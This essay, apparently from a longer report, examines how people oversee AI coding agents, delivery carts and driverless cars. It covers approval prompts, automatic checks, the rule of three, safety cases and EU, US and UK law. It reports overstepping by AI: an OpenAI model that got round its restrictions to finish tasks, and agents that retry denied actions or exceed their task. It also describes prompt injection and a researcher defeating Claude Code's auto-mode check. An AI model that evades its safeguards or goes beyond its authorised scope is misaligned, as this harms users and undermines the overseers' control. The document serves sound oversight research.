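| Approve listed actions | Unlisted actions should be easy to undo | Unlisted commands shouldn't be able to start other programs | Low for anything unlisted |
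| Automatic check | Most actions should be easy to undo | Only what the task requires, since the check will miss some errors | Low enough to accept an occasional miss |
| Free action in isolation | Staff can rebuild everything from copies | No live data, passwords or open network | Limited to the work inside |

Approval doesn't make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on the tool and on how much work it takes to undo the effects. If the hospital has no backup of its delivery records, deleting them is permanent even if a programmer approved it. Making a backup may do more good than adding an approval prompt.

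The hospital can set different limits for different actions. The agent could work freely on a copy of the dispatch software, submit changes to the shared version if they pass an automatic check, and wait for a programmer's approval before restarting the live system.

### Five roles for the user

A permission setting determines whether an agent needs approval before it acts, but not who plans the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates each level with the same agent handling the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

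| Role | Who plans | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary |
| Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's |
| Consultant | The agent | Offers expertise and preferences and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | The agent | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off important actions |
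| Observer | The agent | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The consultant and the approver are easy to confuse. Before writing the report, the agent might ask a consultant what to include, but it would choose a format itself and ask an approver only to confirm that choice.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, and is unlikely to do much harm.

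A programmer who approves every command but leaves the plan to the agent is closest to Feng and colleagues' approver, although their approver would see far fewer requests. Someone who uses an automatic check isn't necessarily an observer, because Claude Code's users can interrupt and redirect the agent, whereas an observer can only switch it off.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to help companies sort their agents by risk, with stricter controls for riskier agents. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates, and that a new tool or environment should require a new certificate.

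To find an agent's autonomy level, they propose running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding help until it reaches a required score. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that autonomy is separate from capability. A developer might design an agent to work entirely alone, but if it kept failing, the test would place it at a lower level. The result would be useful, but it would show how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much it is designed to seek.

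### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined what users do in practice, drawing on millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code provided whole sessions, so Anthropic could follow the agent's work from start to finish. Anthropic's public service provided a broader sample of 998,481 tool calls from many companies' agents, but Anthropic could examine each call only in isolation. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and staff did not read it.

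People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but approve fewer steps in advance and intervene when something needs correcting.

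That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that they may attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention. Interruptions are also often unrelated to safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

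The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. This suggests the agent can sometimes recognise when it is unsure. But Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counting its questions also can't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

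The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic thinks that better models were only part of the reason and that users were allowing existing models less autonomy than they could handle. Turn length isn't enough to support that conclusion, because a long turn shows that nobody stopped the agent, but not that its work was good. Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence, although Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

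On the public service, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step is impractical when there are many. Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the real rates of human involvement are probably lower.

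In August 2026, Claude Code began starting new sessions in auto mode on most individual and team plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version of 12 November, reports that interactive sessions now start that way on every plan. At the time of the February study, users had to choose to stop approving actions. Because automatic approval is now the default, a further rise in its use would be poor evidence of growing trust.

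### Human reviewers and the automatic check

Anthropic explained the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), arguing that most people weren't really reviewing the prompts, since they approved 97% of them. The high approval rate alone proves little, because careful reviewers would also approve most commands if nearly all of them were safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they thought harder about plans than about single commands. The form of the request may partly explain the difference. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* observes that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common kind of prompt shows only a raw, single-line command.

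Anthropic tested the reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic then compared their answers with what auto mode would have done with the same commands. The table is derived from the totals Anthropic published.

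| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so making them review everything it let through would have raised the number blocked to 943. People who saw far fewer prompts might do better, but the test didn't measure this.

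Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits research on automation bias and fading attention, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even at the start testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They were working in a test environment and had little to lose from a bad command. Programmers protecting their own work might be more careful.

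Anthropic paid for this comparison and published it to support a change to its own product. The article doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic had earlier reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real use, so it doesn't block everything. In the same use, it missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped.

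Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not an experiment, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through and wants more independent confirmation of the results. He worries less about an agent's accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models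 in auto mode. Willison would still rather keep agents from reaching data or tools they could use to do harm. He had written in March that he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections much more than a check that relies on AI.

A practical advantage of his position is that if an agent can't reach the hospital's patient records, the hospital doesn't have to estimate how often a classifier would stop the agent from sending them somewhere. But an agent without access to anything important can't do everything the hospital might want, such as restarting the dispatch system, so some actions will still need a person or a check.

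### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent should go or how much risk it should take. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, compared with the 17% Anthropic reported for real use.

The difference between the two figures is large, but they come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues chose cases where it is hard to judge whether an action is authorised, while the commands in Anthropic's August test were clearly dangerous. Ji and colleagues also ran their test before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Their result is still serious, because people often give vague instructions. If a programmer at the hospital tells the agent to "clear out the old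 delivery records", a check can't determine from the command alone whether last month's records count as old.

*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later got past the check in most of a small number of trials. These trials can't establish how often an attack would succeed, but they show that the check can be defeated, even though all 720 earlier attempts failed.

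Yan's study compared three approval settings. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the 10 actions that an automatic check had flagged. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

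| | Approving each action | Automatic check | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision until an action came up. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, while the group asked to approve every action approved only 40% of the excessive ones. Perhaps people who had set rules felt already protected, but the study didn't test this. The difference between the rules and the automatic check was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising.

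The automatic check flagged all seven excessive actions, so every one that went ahead in that group did so because a person approved it. Even a check that flags every excessive action therefore gives limited protection if the person reviewing them approves them anyway.

People in Yan's study refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, even though a lounge pass is much less alarming than a dangerous command. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had plenty of practice at spotting them. Each prompt also described the action in plain language and included the amount of money or the recipient. This suggests that people can review actions reasonably well when prompts are few, clear and often worth refusing. Coding agents have usually shown people many unclear prompts, few of which were worth refusing.

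### The cost of reviewing agents

In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about 7.9 seconds on each. The automatic check cut the number of prompts by 44% but approval time by only 16%, because people spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt. A designer who counts only the prompts will overestimate the time saved. Approval time adds up for heavy users, and Anthropic reports in a later study that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

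Suppose the hospital's coding agent takes 10,000 actions over a project, 10 of them dangerous, and a programmer costs $60 an hour. Reviewing every action at 7.9 seconds each takes about 22 hours and costs about $1,300. If the programmers catch 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop one or two, at an average cost of about $970 each. If clearer prompts raised the catch rate to 60%, they would stop six at about $220 each. If auto mode caught 89%, it would stop about nine. It would also wrongly block about 40 safe actions if its error rate on them were 0.4%.

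This calculation assumes that the programmer pays equal attention to every prompt. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each prompt uses up some of that attention. By the three-hundredth routine approval, a person is tired and in the habit of clicking "approve", so a dangerous request is more likely to get through than if the agent had asked only five times. Adding a prompt for a harmless action can therefore make the system less safe as well as slower.

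Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had gone ahead automatically. Some users had turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

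Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that review becomes the bottleneck when agents run for hours or several run at once. The fan-out calculation for the hospital's carts partly supports this. If an agent runs for 30 seconds between prompts and each prompt takes 7.9 seconds to answer, one programmer has time for fewer than five agents, even if no agent ever waits and the programmer does nothing else.

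A user may also have to refuse an action more than once, because agents often look for another way when denied permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. If the user objected to the aim, a second attempt can feel like a serious breach of trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* The paper also warns that an agent can stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. For example, the hospital might let its agent edit any file in the dispatch software, ask it to correct ward locations, and find that it has also rewritten the ranking of urgent deliveries. A permission list wouldn't catch this, but a programmer who compared the changes with the original request might.

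### Full autonomy or monitoring

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. The paper ranks systems by how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Errors can compound over several steps, and actions that are safe separately can be harmful together. An agent with access to private data can also spread it further than a person would.

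Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit from full autonomy that justifies these risks, and they prefer systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. The worry about losing control also has some basis in practice, since AI companies reported several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope.

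How far the argument applies to a coding agent depends on what counts as full autonomy. Claude Code routinely writes and runs code, which would put it at the top of the scale, but the paper's main objection is to agents that do so beyond limits set by people. An agent in a properly configured sandbox stays within such limits, even if nobody approves its individual actions. Feng and colleagues think an agent whose user can only observe may be justified in such a sandbox, or where a person's intervention would make the result worse.

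Risk also depends on what an agent does with its autonomy. In Anthropic's February study, agents that ran routine checks on computer systems scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Requests about moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Claude assigned these scores, and people probably give agents more freedom on tasks they already consider safe, so it may still be true that giving the same agent more freedom makes it riskier. But the scores suggest that a limit based on autonomy alone would restrict many harmless agents and miss some dangerous ones.

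Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every step, as long as they can see what it is doing and intervene when it matters. It advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Anthropic benefits commercially from this advice, but its test and the interviews with practitioners both support its case against step-by-step approval.

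The evidence for monitoring is weaker. Experienced users do interrupt their agents, but nobody has shown how often they interrupt the dangerous actions. The earlier research on operators gives reason for doubt, since people are poor at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong, and few programmers will watch all of a 45-minute run. Software is also a favourable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because developers can test and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

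Monitoring fails if the first sign of trouble is an action that nobody can reverse. Mitchell and colleagues' case for human control is strongest for these actions, and having a person approve them need not take long. If 0.8% of the hospital agent's 10,000 actions are irreversible, as on Anthropic's public service, a programmer who spent 12 seconds on each of the 80 would need 16 minutes. The programmer would also be more likely to read them carefully than if they were mixed in with the other 9,920.

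The hospital would still need a reliable way to recognise those 80 actions. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their possible consequences and simulated a rule forbidding each category in turn. These rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. If the hospital's classifier did as badly, about 11 irreversible actions would go ahead without a prompt. The hospital should therefore also keep backups and withhold from the agent any password it doesn't need.

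## Showing that the operator can be removed, and settling who is responsible

If the cart operators at the invented hospital stepped in throughout a year without an injury, that record reflects the carts and the operators together. It could have come from either excellent carts that hardly needed watching or poor carts with alert operators, so it isn't enough reason to remove the operators.

### Separating the machine's record from the pair's

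To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to log every intervention as well as every injury. Each entry has to include the sensor readings from the preceding seconds, what the cart was about to do, what the operator did instead, and which software version was running. Engineers can then replay the situation in a simulator without the operator.

Suppose the carts make 30,000 trips with an operator on duty and nobody is hurt, but operators intervene 600 times. In 594 of the replays, the cart stops by itself or does nothing worse than scrape a wall. In the other six, it hits someone. Without operators, then, the carts would have injured someone about once in every 5,000 trips.

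*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts from Waymo's early driving, most of it with a trained driver at the wheel. Of these, 18 happened on the road, and the other 29 happened in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over.

Replays depend on assumptions about other people, since a simulated visitor may step aside later than a real one would. They are still needed, because counting only the trips on which nobody intervened would leave out the hard ones, where operators stepped in.

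### The rule of three

Eventually the hospital has to let some carts run without an operator. Suppose it starts with the routes that avoid the emergency department and the operating theatres, which carry 800 of its 1,200 daily trips. If each trip has a chance p of harming someone, independently of the others, the chance of n trips in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. A machine with a high p could still have a lucky run, so the hospital looks for the value of p at which a run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

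(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no harm, the rate of harm is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| To show less than one harm in | Trips needed without harm | Time at 800 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trips | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10,000 trips | 30,000 | 38 days |
| 100,000 trips | 300,000 | About a year |
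| 1,000,000 trips | 3,000,000 | About ten years |

If one trip causes harm, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if two trips do, it becomes 6.3. One injury in 30,000 trips therefore weakens the result from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300.

The trial itself can be dangerous. Carts that harm someone once in 10,000 trips would cause an average of three injuries in the 30,000 trips needed to rule out that rate. The average would also be three for any other target rate. A hospital that can't accept those injuries needs good evidence of safety before the trial starts.

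The trips are also less independent than the formula assumes. All 40 carts run the same software, so a fault that appears only when the fire doors close could affect every cart at once, after 38 days without an alarm.

Ten years is too long to wait. Fifty hospitals with the same carts could collect three million trips in 75 days, if their buildings were similar enough. For rare dangers, the hospital could stage tests. Suppose a child runs out in front of a cart once in 10,000 trips. If the hospital spends a few days staging this 300 times with a dummy and the cart never touches it, the rule of three puts the cart's failure rate below one in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one such collision in a million trips. However, the tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to stage, and a dummy on a rail moves more predictably than a child.

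A software update interrupts the count, because the earlier trips tested a program that the carts no longer run. If the hospital restarts from zero and updates the carts every 30 days, no version makes more than 24,000 trips, so the most the hospital can show is that the rate of harm is below one in 8,000 trips. Refusing updates would keep the count going but leave the carts with faults that the supplier knows how to fix.

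A more sensible policy depends on what the update changes. The old count probably still applies if the update changes the colour of the carts' lights, but it doesn't apply if the update changes how they detect obstacles. In that case, engineers can still run the new detector on recordings of earlier trips and examine every case where its output differs from the old one's. The hospital should keep an injury in the count even if the supplier says that an update has fixed the cause.

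### Waymo's record without a driver

For cars, the required test distances once looked impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three again gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars, and would need other methods as well.

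Waymo has now driven about that far, reporting more than 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting that death alone would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are far more common.

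The main peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. Their benchmark was the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

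The adjustment for unreported crashes is a weak point. Waymo has had to report incidents that most drivers would ignore, while Americans report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand.

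By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable were subjective, but Waymo would have had about 203 crashes at the human rate. The researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 reportable crashes to account for the whole difference.

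Waymo's advantage varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this figure rests on about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers would have had roughly two crashes, so it means very little. The results for the other three cities suggest that a fleet's average is a poor guide to how it will perform somewhere new.

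The IIHS study left out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run without a driver, and it couldn't match human mileage to Waymo's by time of day or type of vehicle. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that a journal has since accepted two more Waymo studies on the benchmark, about how the time and place of driving affect risk.

Nobody died in the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. But by the rule of three, 50 million miles without a fatal crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that the fatal crash rate is below six per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

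Injury comparisons have another problem because an empty car has no passengers to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. In a sample of more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, that 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang's preprint suggests that part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars driving empty. It compares only what happens once a crash has occurred, so it doesn't contradict the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often.

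The newest figures come from Waymo itself, which claims that up to June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The difference is far too large to be luck, though an error in the benchmark could exaggerate it. The total also combines many versions of the software, and analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

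Together, the studies give good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed and injured people less often than human drivers in the places where they operate. Remote agents answered the cars' requests throughout, so the studies don't show that the cars can operate without any human help. Crash rates also leave out other harms, such as a Waymo car delaying an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut.

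### Safety cases and staged release

A hospital will not collect evidence from 50 million miles of cart travel, but it can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Part of the safety case for the invented hospital might look like this.

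| Claim | Evidence | Restore the operator if |
|---|---|---|
| The carts very rarely hit anyone | 30,000 trips without harm, and staged tests with a dummy | A cart injures someone, or near misses exceed an agreed rate |
| The carts ask when they need help | Random checks of trips without a request | The checks find more errors than agreed |
| A stopped cart can wait safely | A drill with every fire door shut | A stopped cart holds up a bed or a trolley |
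| The map matches the building | A weekly inspection | A ward moves or builders close a corridor |
| The evidence applies to the current software | Replays of earlier trips | An update changes how the carts detect obstacles or steer |

Splitting the argument this way lets a reviewer challenge each claim separately. For instance, a good count of trips can't make up for an outdated map.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft in service for so long was already safe. The hospital should therefore ask someone with no stake in the purchase to look for faults in its safety case, rather than leave the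 whole job to the supplier.

Staged release then starts where a mistake would do the least damage. The hospital could first have the software plan routes while porters push the carts, and compare its choices with theirs. After that, two carts might run unsupervised at night on one floor, at walking pace, before the hospital adds more carts, busier hours and the routes past the emergency department. Waymo expanded in a similar way. Teoh and colleagues report that its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and that it started in San Francisco with 70,000 miles in 2022.

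Before the carts first run alone, the hospital should agree on the conditions for bringing the operator back. Once it has cut the staff and announced the savings, managers will find it easier to explain away a near miss. The hospital will also need people who can return to the operator's role, and staff who haven't helped a cart for a year will need practice first.

Cruise, which once competed with Waymo, had to bring people back into its cars after a crash. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permit, and Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. It returned to the roads in 2024 with people behind the wheel. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

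*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different kind of pause. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got round its restrictions to finish a task, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused internal use, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

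It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue, so the user responds to requests instead of watching constantly.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. But OpenAI evaluated the safeguards itself and didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three. The account is most useful for showing that OpenAI could stop the model quickly because only a limited group was using it under monitoring.

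### What three legal texts require

A designer with strong evidence that the operator can be removed may still have to keep one, because the law sometimes requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include software that sorts job applicants and safety components in certain regulated products. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

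Article 14 mostly leaves the overseer's role open. An employer could have someone approve each rejection of a job applicant, or have someone review a sample and stop the software if necessary, as long as the oversight suits the risk. But when software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Driverless cars fall largely outside Article 14 because the EU regulates them through its rules for approving vehicles.

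These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

American weapons policy also avoids prescribing a single role for the operator. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further help from an operator. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

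The directive doesn't ban any of the three. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every situation. The directive also addresses the problem of software updates by requiring that a system be tested again when the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning.

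Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows how hard the definitions are to apply. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks. The same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the user's orders. In another example, an operator sends a swarm of drones to strike a specific formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The Pentagon's directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake.

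The text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the latest publicly known version is from January 2023. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit how far commanders and operators can use their judgement.

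The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility most explicitly. It creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who is in position to drive while an authorised system drives the car. While the system is on, the user-in-charge can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

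If the car asks the user to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare and must cope safely if they don't respond. Once that period ends, the user is legally the driver again. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The Act's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted ones. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

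### Operators who absorb the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest operator, even if that operator had little control over what happened. Elish compares this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, with the operator absorbing the blame and protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

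One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the control system had sent the command to close it. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and received much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. Public discussion focused on their mistakes.

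Two accidents are too few to show how often this happens, and blaming the operator is sometimes fair. The Tempe operator broke her employer's rules, but prosecutors charged her and not Uber, which had designed her job. Elish's argument holds even when operators are at fault, as long as their share of the blame is larger than their share of the control.

One way to test the three legal texts is therefore to ask whether each places responsibility elsewhere when an operator lacked the time, information or authority to prevent a failure.

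The British Act does so most clearly, because it takes criminal liability away from a person who isn't driving. But this protection ends after the takeover period, when a driver may have hold of the wheel but not yet be steering steadily. In one experiment, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds for their steering to settle. The protection also applies only to authorised systems. A test driver in an unauthorised prototype would still be the driver in law, so the Act would not have protected the Tempe operator. It also doesn't protect the far larger number of people who supervise level 2 cars, although it restricts marketing that could lead them to think the car drives itself.

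Article 14 improves the operator's position before anything goes wrong. A company that gives an overseer no training, or no power to stop the system, breaks the law, and any fine falls on the company rather than the overseer. But the Act gives overseers no immunity. The stop button could even make their position worse, because an employer can ask afterwards why nobody pressed it. Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias has a similar weakness, since the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator knew that they shouldn't trust such a warning alone. How much Article 14 helps depends largely on whether regulators take "effectively" to mean that somebody has tested the overseers, or only that the organisation has appointed them.

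According to the Department of Defense summary, the American directive makes the people who authorise or direct the use of a weapon, as well as those who operate it, responsible for acting with appropriate care. This makes it harder to blame only the operator. But because the directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, an investigator could decide after a failure that the operator should have used more. An operator who has four seconds to assess a target needs to know beforehand how much judgement is expected.

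The invented hospital can settle who is responsible in its own rules. Whoever signs the safety case should answer for the decision to let the carts run alone, and operators should answer only for requests that reached them with enough information and time to respond. The hospital can use its drills to decide how much time is enough. If 19 out of 20 operators respond within 12 seconds, it shouldn't discipline someone for failing to stop a cart in three seconds.
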